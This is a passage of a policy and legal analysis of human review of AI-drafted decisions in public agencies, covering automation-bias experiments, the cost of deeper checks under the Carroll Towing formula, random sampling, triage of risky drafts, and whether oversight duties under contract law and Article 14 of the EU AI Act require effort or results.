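Reviewers can also trust a system too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a randomly chosen group of physicians access to a language model in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Those with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

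These physicians had access to better answers than their own and gained almost nothing from them. Spitzer and colleagues likewise found that the language model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. These results suggest that people don't simply accept whatever a machine tells them, and they mean that rejecting output more often would not always improve decisions.

The detection rate leaves out the errors that reviewers add. In the invented agency, 9,800 of the 10,000 weekly drafts are right, and the 5-minute check catches 80 of the 200 that are wrong. If reviewers also wrongly change more than 0.8% of the right drafts, they add more errors than they remove. In the knee experiment, clinicians gave a wrong answer in about 0.7% of the readings where the AI was right. An office with a quick check and a fairly accurate system could easily be near the point where reviewers add as many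 errors as they remove.

This is not a reason to drop the check, because the agency may care more about a wrongful refusal than about an overpayment, and an official may know something that is not in the system's data. But the agency needs to measure the wrong changes officials make as well as the errors they miss.

### Recruiters, lenders and public officials

A benefits decision must be fair as well as accurate, and reviewers bring their own preferences to it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how these preferences combine with an AI system's bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real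 people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

One group of professionals had no AI. Another received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" system that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

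The professionals followed the two systems' recommendations at the same low rate. Even when a recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion (reluctance to use a machine's advice) rather than automation bias.

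Yet this weak influence changed who was treated unfairly. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair system, that preference disappeared, and the generic system led them to discriminate against women and Italians. An agency whose reviewers often override the system could still end up with the system's bias in its decisions.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose work Gaudeul and colleagues cite, tested for automation bias in public administration. They showed Dutch participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They expected automation bias but found none, since participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. Participants could still have deferred to both, so the result does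 not show that they judged independently.

In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the advice came from a machine or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. When they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias and, this time, no selective adherence. They ran that study soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to investigate childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

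Selective adherence is worse for an oversight duty than a low detection rate alone. If officials question doubtful refusals for some claimants but accept them for others, the average detection rate could look acceptable while one group gets hardly any protection. The agency would have to measure detection separately for each group, just as South Wales Police should have compared its software's errors across groups.

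The law distinguishes fully automated decisions from human ones and relies on the human to make a decision fair and sound. Drawing on psychological research, Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024) argue in *Automation Bias in Public Administration* that a human decision cannot reliably serve this purpose because of automation bias. The Dutch experiments weaken the claim that people defer to machines in particular, but most of the argument still holds, because a person who accepts advice when it matches a stereotype does not make the decision fairer either.

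### Rare errors

In the experiments with doctors, the advice was wrong between 9% and 50% of the time. In the invented agency, 2% of the drafts are wrong, and a better system might bring that down to 0.5%. An official who spends half an hour on each draft checks about 15 a day, so would receive a wrong one roughly every three days at 2% and every two and a half weeks at 0.5%.

According to Naito, reviewers check less when errors are rare, and miss a disproportionate share of them. After a week of checks that find nothing, the next check seems like wasted effort, and a reviewer with a quota has a good reason to hurry. The remaining errors are probably also harder to see, because improving a model tends to remove the obvious ones.

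Naito's formula for undetected errors can show whether this cancels the benefit of a better system. The number of errors that get through is V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p is the share that are wrong, and d is the detection rate. With 10,000 drafts a week, 2% of them wrong, and a 90% detection rate, 20 wrong decisions leave the office each week. If a new version of the system makes only 50 errors a week, but reviewers relax and catch just 40% of them, 30 wrong decisions leave the office. The new version reduces the number of wrong decisions only if reviewers catch more than 60% of its errors.

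If an office's reviewers caught only 40% of the original 200 errors, 120 got through. The upgraded model makes 50 errors, so fewer get through even if the reviewers catch none. A better model therefore reduces missed errors at an office whose review was this weak, but can increase them where review was good and then slackened.

The check is also harder to justify by its results when errors are rare. If 50 drafts a week are wrong and reviewers catch 40% of them, they fix 20 decisions. They would cancel that benefit by wrongly changing 0.2% of the correct drafts.

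The agency may not notice any of this from its own records, which show only the errors its reviewers catch. In the example, that number would drop from 180 a week to 20. A manager could easily credit the whole drop to the new system, when part of it comes from reviewers who have stopped looking. The agency could separate the two explanations by planting known mistakes among the drafts, provided the planted mistakes are rare and subtle enough to resemble real ones.

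### Which remedies have been tested

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) surveyed earlier reviews and found that they mostly recommend remedies without assessing how well the remedies work. The individual experiments provide some evidence, but seldom a clean comparison.

In two experiments, people still followed flawed AI advice after being warned about it. Before the knee test, the researchers told clinicians how accurate the system was, showed them examples of its mistakes, and urged them not to rely on it entirely, especially when its confidence was low. The screen also showed the confidence level in colour. The clinicians were still misled most often in a range where the stated confidence was only 25%. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers told participants that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate, but participants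 followed that system as often as the fair one. Neither experiment had a group without warnings, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

**Training and expertise.** The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still lost many points to faulty advice. Since all of them were trained, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have lost more. Training may do more to help people use good advice than to help them catch faulty advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work in which language models seemed to help doctors more when combined with AI-literacy training.

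The evidence that subject expertise helps is clearer. In the knee study, the AI misled the sports medicine experts about 1.6 times each and the non-specialists 4.5 times. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. If an agency can afford either a day of AI training for every clerk or a few reviewers who know benefits law well, this evidence favours the reviewers.

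**Explanations.** Spitzer and colleagues report the largest gain. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only an answer. The researchers attribute this to radiologists being better able to spot the model's mistakes. Their figures give only limited support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. The reasoning seems to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

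The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% compared with 75%). The advantage persisted in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but it was not significant in cases where every format was right or every format was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation comes from the same system as the answer, so reading it verifies the answer only if the reader compares it with something else.

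The knee researchers calculated what would have happened if clinicians had not seen the AI's diagnosis for the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead them. The AI would have misled clinicians 77 times instead of 132, a drop of 41.7%, while its helpful corrections would have dropped by only 3.2%. Total mistakes would have fallen much less, from 290 to 265. The researchers calculated these figures from existing answers and did not rerun the test. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that withholding advice works best when the human is more accurate than the model, and that showing all the advice is better when the model is more accurate.

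A reviewer who records a decision before seeing the AI's answer makes that decision without its influence. The knee data give a rough estimate of how many AI errors this could catch. The clinicians' unaided answers differed from the AI's in about 18% of readings, and those readings included about 77% of the AI's errors. A second person could have concentrated on them. The remaining errors would have gone unnoticed because the clinician had given the same wrong answer as the AI.

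Having officials decide before they see the AI's draft takes longer. Clinicians working alone took 14 seconds per scan, compared with 9.4 with the AI. It may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues mention research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Deciding first is therefore better suited to finding the system's errors than to helping officials decide. An agency could use it for a random sample of claims and let officials see the draft immediately for the rest.

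Research in social psychology suggests that people think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to justify a decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed a follow-up experiment to test whether this reduces selective adherence. But it also matters who the reviewer answers to. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer who has to justify every delay to a manager, but never a wrong refusal, is held accountable for speed rather than for correct decisions.

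The same professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test this, but it seems worth trying, because reviewers who get no feedback cannot learn which drafts to doubt.

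### More minutes and more checking

The patent evidence suggests that the same person reviews worse with less time, so a quota that allows only seconds per draft is a bad sign. But review time is a poor guide when comparing different people. Reading the knee scans without AI, the experts took 8.8 seconds on average and were right 96.5% of the time, while the non-specialists took 16.1 seconds and were right 79% of the time. With the AI's help, the non-specialists became faster and much more accurate.

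How reviewers use their time matters more than how much they have. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, an experiment on choosing job candidates with AI, found that how intensively people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. If the benefits agency gives its officials another ten minutes for each draft, an official who spends them rereading it will probably find spelling mistakes and the occasional contradiction. But if the draft gives the wrong income and is otherwise consistent, rereading cannot reveal the error and may make the official more confident in the draft. An official who works out the income from the payslips before looking at the AI's figure has a good chance of finding the error, perhaps in half the time.

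If the aim is to find wrong income figures, rereading the draft hardly helps, however long it takes, so it would fall short of reasonable efforts even on Flaux's lenient reading. Comparing the figures with the payslips would probably be enough on that reading.

Officials also can't check a figure independently unless the agency gives them access to its source and the system shows which document it came from. If finding the right payslip takes twelve minutes, the extra ten minutes will not be enough, and most officials will go back to rereading the draft.

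## Setting the depth and coverage of checks at government scale

If reviewers at the hypothetical benefits agency spent ten more minutes on each of its 10,000 weekly drafts, the extra work would take 1,667 hours a week, or about 45 full-time reviewers. The agency has to choose how deeply to check each draft and how many drafts to check. Both choices depend on what reviewers cost and how much harm a missed error does.

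### How much there is to check

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They had deployed or piloted about half of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the increase reflected new uses, better reporting and growth at NASA, which alone reported 425 uses, up roughly 2,260%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the overall rise at 69%, and warns that agencies compile their own lists and that some offices are unsure what to include.

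Uses of generative AI, the kind that drafts text, have grown faster. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that they rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at 11 agencies. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign group Open Rights Group, counts more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts in the UK, worth a reported £3.35 billion.

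These figures measure adoption rather than reviewers' workload, since one "use" might produce a single report a year or a million letters. Agencies seldom publish how long staff spend checking each output, but figures exist for two tools similar to the one in the benefits example.

Nevada's employment agency is introducing a Google system that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. Without the system, an employee takes three hours on average to review the hearing and write the decision, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The system produces a ruling in five minutes, which an employee then has to review. The agency's spokesperson expects the review to take 10 to 30 minutes, according to an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. Even with a 30-minute review, an average ruling would take 35 minutes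 instead of three hours.

Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes a critic who expects these savings only if the review is "very cursory". Whether 30 minutes is enough depends on the kind of error. In testing, the system cited the wrong Nevada statutes and failed to use all the documents from the hearing. The agency's director said it had since dealt with both problems, though The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that disappointing accuracy delayed the launch. A reviewer can look up a statute in a minute or two, but has to read the documents to notice that a ruling leaves one out. Half an hour may be too short to read a thick file, unless the reviewer also attended the hearing. Google's contract required 90% accuracy, so the system could meet its target with one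 ruling in ten wrong.

The British Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. After small pilots in 2024, it estimated that the tool could save 23 minutes per case. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, gives the saving as 32% of the time officials spent reviewing transcripts, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49.

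But those officials saw only summaries that technical specialists had already checked. According to another ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the specialists reviewed every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes are a saving in the decision-makers' time, so they would not include the specialists' work. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with the interview, the pilot lost time overall. Even after this screening, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Open Rights Group objects that checking adds to the workload and that errors may move the backlog to the courts. When the minister answered, the Home Office had not yet put the tool into operational use.

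### Whether careful review cancels the time saved

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that no agency can both save time and do real review when it uses general-purpose AI, meaning systems based on large language models that can attempt almost any task. They write about policing but expect the same problem in other public services.

A narrow tool like a face-matching system produces a score, and the officer adds something different, such as knowledge of the situation, without having to redo the system's calculation. General-purpose AI produces the summary or analysis that the officer would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. In the first case the officer doesn't need the AI's version, and in the second the officer repeats the work that the AI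 was supposed to save.

Relins and Birks conclude that general-purpose AI saves a police force time only to the extent that the force relaxes its oversight. They recommend pausing operational use in policing until researchers have tested the technology on specific police tasks. Mackenzie-Gray Scott calls the same conflict the "verification-value paradox", and notes that the UK's Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had improved productivity.

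The argument does not cover every government system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five types, from hand-written rules to AI agents, and a benefits office might use any of them. But Relins and Birks would treat a whole process as general-purpose if a language model performs any step in it, so their argument would still apply if an agency put the model inside a tool that looks like a calculator.

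The argument seems largely right for summaries. If a summary of an asylum interview leaves out a threat to the applicant's life, an official can discover this only by going back to the interview. The argument is weaker for outputs that an official can test without redoing the work.

### Checks that cost less than the work

An official can verify the income in a draft by comparing it with the payslips, without deciding the claim again. The official can also reject a draft for one clear mistake before knowing the right decision. Such checks miss some errors, especially omissions, but catch others in a fraction of the time it would take to start again. The conflict that Relins and Birks describe is therefore a matter of degree, because an agency can choose how much of the time it saved to spend on catching errors.

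Software can do some of the checking too. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models how much human effort AI-assisted work needs. In the model, people spend at least a fixed amount of effort checking each unit of output. A better AI system reduces the effort per unit, but the total still grows in proportion to the output. Liang acknowledges assuming this proportionality and names an exception. If a machine can test whether the output is correct, as with computer code that comes with tests, the human checking effort can stop growing. A benefits agency with access to payroll records could have a program compare every income figure with them and send officials only the mismatches.

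Passing an automatic test is limited evidence that AI output is usable. Relins and Birks cite 2025 work by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. Similarly, a draft could state the right income but apply the wrong rule about savings.

Using an AI model to check its own output is riskier. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics under eight slightly different set-ups. All eight gave the same answer for 908 questions, but human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of these, about a fifth. The human coders may have been wrong in some cases. Still, an agency that runs a model several times and accepts the answers that match will miss the mistakes the model makes every time.

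### The cost-benefit test of negligence

An agency that can always pay for more checking needs a way to decide when to stop. Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, has a well-known test for this. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour.

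In January 1944 a tug was moving barges between two crowded piers. Two men from the tug adjusted the lines holding a group of six barges, but the lines failed and the barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her owner's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. She sank with her cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether the attendant's absence was the owner's fault.

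Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty to take precautions depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. For example, it is negligent to omit a £50 precaution that would prevent a 1% chance of losing £10,000, because its expected benefit is £100.

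Hand offered the algebra tentatively and put no numbers into it. He wrote that no general rule could settle when an attendant must be aboard, and that the barge must not become the attendant's prison. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse, because hasty work was likely in a busy wartime harbour. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

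Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the formula to people who oversee AI and finds that the burden, B, is often impossible to define. If a hospital uses a system because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot verify the result with any amount of effort. B then approaches infinity, and the hospital can never be found negligent under the formula. Benefits decisions rarely have this problem, because an official can work out a claimant's entitlement from the file. The burden is then mostly reviewers' time, which can be priced.

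People who receive a wrong benefits decision usually appeal rather than sue for negligence, so the formula can help make the choice here but is not the law that governs it. Suppose reviewers cost £30 an hour. Light checks of 5 minutes each take 833 hours a week and catch 80 of the 200 wrong drafts. Full checks of 30 minutes each take 5,000 hours and catch 180. The extra 4,167 hours cost £125,000 a week and catch 100 more errors, so each additional error caught takes about 42 hours, or £1,250.

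The formula gives the same result for a single draft. The extra 25 minutes cost £12.50 (B). Since 2% of drafts are wrong and the full check raises the detection rate by 50 percentage points, the extra time has a 1% chance of preventing a wrong decision. The full check is therefore worth its cost if a wrong decision does more than £1,250 of harm. If the system got only 0.5% of drafts wrong, that threshold would be £5,000.

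### Why each extra minute catches less

Comparing 5 minutes of checking with 30 doesn't show the effect of the times in between. Reviewers tend to find the obvious errors first, so they find fewer with further effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this pattern in a mathematical model of a worker who can hand a task to AI and then choose how hard to check the result.

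One formula they use for the chance of detecting an error is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort and α is the worker's ability to check. Another is 1 − 1/(1 + αs). Both rise steeply at first and then flatten. If 5 minutes of checking catches 40% of errors, the first formula gives 95% for 30 minutes and the second gives 80%. The benefits agency's 90% lies between them. The table adds two more invented points to the agency's curve.

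| Minutes per draft | Reviewer hours a week | Errors caught, out of 200 | Cost of each additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 833 | 80 | £313 |
| 10 | 1,667 | 120 | £625 |
| 20 | 3,333 | 160 | £1,250 |
| 30 | 5,000 | 180 | £2,500 |

The average of £1,250 per error for moving from 5 minutes to 30 therefore hides a range, from £625 for some errors to £2,500 for others. An agency that compared only those two options might reject the whole increase because the last ten minutes were too expensive. These figures leave out any correct drafts that reviewers spoil, which would raise the cost in every row.

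The calculation also assumes that the agency controls how much effort its reviewers put into checking. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker decides this by weighing the effort against a personal reward for a correct result and a personal penalty for a wrong one. Both may be much smaller than what the institution gains or loses. A worker who finds an error also has to redo the task, which discourages looking for one. The model therefore predicts that some workers will check less than their institution wants, even if they are rational and have no automation bias.

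Consider a reviewer who has already spent 5 minutes on a draft. Another 5 minutes has a 0.4% chance of exposing an error, because 2% of drafts are wrong and the extra time catches another 20% of those. A reviewer who thinks only of their own workload would find the extra check worthwhile if missing an error were at least as bad for them as 21 hours of extra work. Few employers impose a penalty close to that.

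Huang and colleagues show that changing workers' incentives through rewards and penalties can make the institution's results worse as well as better, as can improving the AI. The agency can still pay for the extra minutes, but it needs separate evidence that reviewers spend them on checking.

### What a wrong refusal costs

The right depth depends heavily on L, the harm from a wrong decision. If every error underpaid a claimant by £40 and the agency corrected it the next month, even light checks would cost far more than they saved. If each error instead wrongly refused a benefit of £400 a month, and the claimant went without it for six months, the loss of £2,400 would justify 20 minutes of checking per draft but not quite 30. If one in twenty of these claimants also lost their home, and the agency valued that harm at £30,000, the average loss would rise to £3,900, which would justify the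 full 30 minutes.

Nobody knows these figures precisely, and the agency's estimate of the harm of an eviction determines whether it needs another 45 reviewers. The formula is still useful because it makes that estimate explicit. An agency that chooses 5-minute checks over 10-minute ones is implicitly judging that an average wrong decision does less than £625 of harm, and it should be prepared to defend that figure in public.

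The owner of the *Anna C* risked its own barge by leaving it unattended, whereas a benefits agency pays for the checks but claimants suffer from the errors. L must therefore include the full £2,400, even though the agency keeps that money. Claimants also do much of the work of correcting errors, by noticing the mistake, collecting evidence and appealing. Mackenzie-Gray Scott warns that AI can reduce officials' administrative work while increasing the public's in this way. The agency's accounts don't include the time claimants spend on this work, so an estimate of L based on those accounts will be too low.

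Some harm is also irreversible. A late payment can clear rent arrears but cannot restore a tenancy that has ended. Mackenzie-Gray Scott sorts public tasks by how much they vary and by whether errors could interfere with human rights. AI suits routine tasks whose errors would probably not interfere with those rights, or would do so only in ways that are ordinarily reversible. Routine tasks where errors could be serious are the hardest to judge, because a reliable system encourages automation bias. Many benefits decisions are probably in this group. For them, an agency could set a minimum depth of checking that it will not reduce to save money, and use the formula only to decide whether to check further.

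More checking can harm claimants if it slows decisions. Nevada argued for its appeals tool on this basis in material on the website of NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology chiefs, saying that delay makes it harder for unemployed people to meet basic needs. If the benefits agency had only 2,500 reviewer hours a week, it could fully check half of its drafts, and the backlog would grow by 5,000 claims a week. Of the people waiting, 98% would have a correct draft. Unless the agency hires more reviewers, the hardship of those waiting belongs in B, whether or not a staff shortage counts as a legal excuse.

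The system's provider may be able to reduce the agency's burden. Htin argues that developers can spend much less on making a system easier to check than all its users would otherwise spend on oversight. The argument draws on the legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If the provider linked every figure in a draft to its source document, and this saved reviewers 2 minutes per draft, the benefits agency would save 333 hours, or £10,000, every week.

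### What a random sample can establish

An agency can estimate how often its decisions are wrong by checking a random sample. Suppose officials pick 300 of the week's decisions at random, redo each one from the original file, and find no errors. If 1% of all the decisions were wrong, the chance of picking 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%, which still allows for nearly 100 wrong decisions a week.

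This limit is approximately three divided by the number of error-free checks. To show that fewer than 0.1% of decisions are wrong, the agency would need about 3,000 checks without an error. At 30 minutes per check, 300 checks take 150 hours and cost £4,500, while 3,000 take 1,500 hours and cost £45,000.

The limit hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes, so 300 checks give nearly the same limit for a million decisions as for 10,000. Measuring an error rate is therefore an exception to Liang's rule that checking grows with output. The rule still applies to correcting errors, because checking a sample helps only the people whose cases are in it. An error rate of 1% across a million decisions affects 10,000 people.

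The calculation assumes that the officials who check the sample find every error in it. If they catch only 40% of the errors, a sample with no detected errors is compatible with an error rate of 2.5%, or 250 wrong decisions a week. The agency should therefore give the sample to its best reviewers. They should check the decisions it issued rather than rerun the claims, because the system may give a different result the second time. When Yorke ran an identical set-up five times, 5.4% of the questions changed topic at least once.

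A sample large enough for the whole agency may be far too small for one group of claimants. If a group makes up 5% of claimants, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Finding no errors in 15 cases is compatible with an error rate of 18% for that group. To compare groups, the agency has to take extra cases from the smaller ones.

Sampling also requires agreement on what counts as an error. Relins and Birks argue that no such standard exists for most open-ended text, because a summary can mislead through emphasis even if every sentence in it is true. This is a serious obstacle to measuring the accuracy of casework summaries, but reviewers can still check narrower questions, such as whether a summary mentions every threat in the interview. For most benefits decisions, the rules define what counts as an error, although officials may disagree about a disability assessment.

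Official guidance mostly leaves each organisation to set its own acceptable error rate. Among the 37 UK and EU policy documents that Yorke analysed, one UK testing framework gives an example threshold, which is that reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A benefits agency that used this threshold could still produce almost 2,000 unacceptable drafts a week.

Sampling has to continue for as long as the system is in use, but many public bodies are not organised to do this. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials, who described approvals tied to particular events, such as starting a project or adding a feature. The officials also reported that staff with heavy workloads saw overseeing imperfect tools as one more burden. A weekly sample is a manageable way to make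 oversight continuous. Ten weekly samples of 300 add up to 3,000 checks, but the agency can combine them only if neither the system nor the mix of claims has changed much in that time.

### Sending the riskiest drafts for deeper checks

With triage, an agency gives some drafts a deeper check than others. Suppose software flags 2,000 of the 10,000 drafts as risky, and these contain 140 of the 200 errors. Reviewers spend 30 minutes on each flagged draft and 5 minutes on each of the others. This takes 1,667 hours, the same as spending 10 minutes on every draft, but it catches 150 errors instead of 120.

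Triage works only if the software flags the drafts most likely to contain errors. If it flagged drafts at random, those drafts would contain about 40 errors, and the agency would catch 100 errors in total, fewer than if it checked every draft equally. At these detection rates, triage catches more errors than equal checking only if the flagged fifth of the drafts contains more than two fifths of the errors.

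If the agency released the unflagged drafts unread, it would save another 667 hours and still catch 126 errors, more than it would by spending 10 minutes on every draft. But 60 claimants would receive a wrong decision that nobody had read, and data protection law would treat all 8,000 unread decisions as solely automated.

Routing can also unintentionally hide errors from reviewers. Yorke tested a rule that would send an output to a person whenever the model's confidence score was below 0.99. The share of outputs flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight set-ups, although all were about equally accurate.

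In the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36% of outputs. The unflagged ones matched the human coding 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all outputs, so the rule helped find doubtful answers. But about a third of the mismatches were among the unflagged outputs. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged outputs were hardly more accurate than the whole set. Yorke cautions that the software may have taken the score before the model reached its final answer. An agency could easily make the same mistake.

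For an agency with 10,000 drafts a week, that range means reviewers could receive as many as 4,100 drafts or as few as 90. In Yorke's experiment, the model was making about as many mistakes as before, but a reviewer would have seen far fewer of them. If the number of drafts sent to reviewers fell sharply like this after an update, a manager might well conclude that the system had improved.

Triage by stakes, instead of by the chance of error, has a different weakness because, as Relins and Birks point out, the stakes of an output depend on what people later do with it. A summary of an incident report may seem like minor paperwork, but a supervisor might later rely on it to decide whether someone needs protection. They suggest treating all policing as high-stakes, which would avoid arguments about which outputs qualify but would not help a police force divide limited time between checks.

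A benefits agency can sort its final decisions more easily, because anyone can see whether a draft refuses a claim. If 3,000 of the 10,000 drafts are refusals, the agency could spend 30 minutes on each refusal and 5 minutes on each award, which would take 2,083 hours a week. It would have to be more cautious with intermediate documents, because a faulty summary of medical evidence can cause a wrong refusal. Such a summary needs as careful a check as the decision that relies on it.

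The agency should fully check a random sample of the drafts it did not flag, whichever way it sorts them. In the triage example, the 8,000 unflagged drafts contain 60 errors, so a sample of 300 would include about two. If the flags became no better than chance, the unflagged drafts would contain 160 errors and the sample about six. One week's sample might not reveal the change, but over four weeks the samples would contain about 24 errors instead of nine. These checks would take 150 hours a week, less than a tenth of the time the agency already spends on review.

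## Writing the oversight duty

Once an agency has decided how deeply to check its AI drafts, it has to turn that decision into a rule for managers and staff. Whoever writes the rule must decide what the check is for, which steps are compulsory, how much effort is required beyond them, what standard that effort is judged by, who owes the duty, and when a draft must not go out. Contract law already has answers to some of these questions, but judges developed them for companies that had negotiated with each other.

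### How well contract standards fit a public agency

The main reason to borrow an efforts standard is that nobody can list in advance every check a claim might need. A duty to make some level of effort also covers checks the drafter did not think of.

However, companies choose their standard and can price it. A buyer who accepts "reasonable" instead of "best" efforts can ask for a discount or walk away. Fontaine (1993), in *Unidroit Principles for International Contracts*, a draft commentary on model contract rules, treats an unusually high price as a sign that a party promised a result rather than just an effort. A benefits claimant pays nothing and has no other agency to go to. Contract law often lets a party protect its own commercial interests, which is fair if the other side agreed to it, but claimants have not agreed to any such terms.

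This does not rule out an efforts standard. Parliament requires employers to take reasonable steps against harassment, and the employees this duty protects did not negotiate it either. But whoever writes the oversight duty must include the protection that claimants could not bargain for, particularly on cost.

Contracts also use efforts standards for results that a party does not fully control. Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings*, a commentary on international trade law, explains that parties use these clauses when success is uncertain at the time they sign. Fontaine gives the example of a space agency that has failed in 22% of its launches. Nobody can expect it to guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit, whereas a firm that promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June has to deliver them. The rules in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article* list four factors that separate a duty of effort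 from a duty of result: the degree of risk, the wording, the price and other terms, and the other party's influence over the outcome.

An official cannot guarantee that they will catch every error in a draft, because even specialists miss some. The outcome also depends on the claimant, since an official may have no way to discover a second job that the claimant did not mention. But an official can guarantee that they will open the file, compare the income with the payslips and hold back an unapproved draft.

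One contract can contain both kinds of duty. Fontaine describes a repair firm that owes best efforts on the general quality of its work but must replace certain parts. An oversight duty can likewise require certain steps absolutely and apply an efforts standard to finding errors.

Contract law is a poorer guide to repeated duties and to enforcement. Most of the companies in the English cases worked towards one event, but the agency repeats its check thousands of times a week, so its duty has to cover the whole process as well as each draft. A company also knows when the planning permission has not arrived and can often afford to sue, while a claimant seldom knows how an official checked a draft. A vague duty is therefore easier to neglect in a benefits office than in a property deal, which is another reason to make the important steps explicit.

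### Whether Article 14 requires success or effort

An efforts clause would be of little use in the EU if Article 14 of the AI Act required a result, and Laux and Ruschemeier come close to reading it that way. They argue that a provider has not done enough by warning users about automation bias if the warning changes nothing. Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", which in their view makes effectiveness "the standard for legal assessment". The requirement would be meaningless if a provider never found out whether its measures worked. They also suggest that over-reliance by reviewers could be evidence that the provider or deployer breached its duty.

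The EU's 2026 amendments give this reading some support, because they explicitly made AI literacy a duty of effort but did not do the same for Article 14.

The case for a duty of effort relies on the rest of the article, which says that oversight must "aim" to prevent or minimise risks and that the provider must enable reviewers to do various things "as appropriate and proportionate". Laux and Ruschemeier also describe practical obstacles to a stricter duty. Researchers are still unsure what causes automation bias and what reduces it. One wrong decision rarely proves that a reviewer was biased, and for some questions, such as whether a shortlist of job candidates was fair, people may not agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators would require every oversight arrangement to be tested by experiment, because of the expense. Pressure to eliminate over-reliance could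 also lead reviewers to reject good output.

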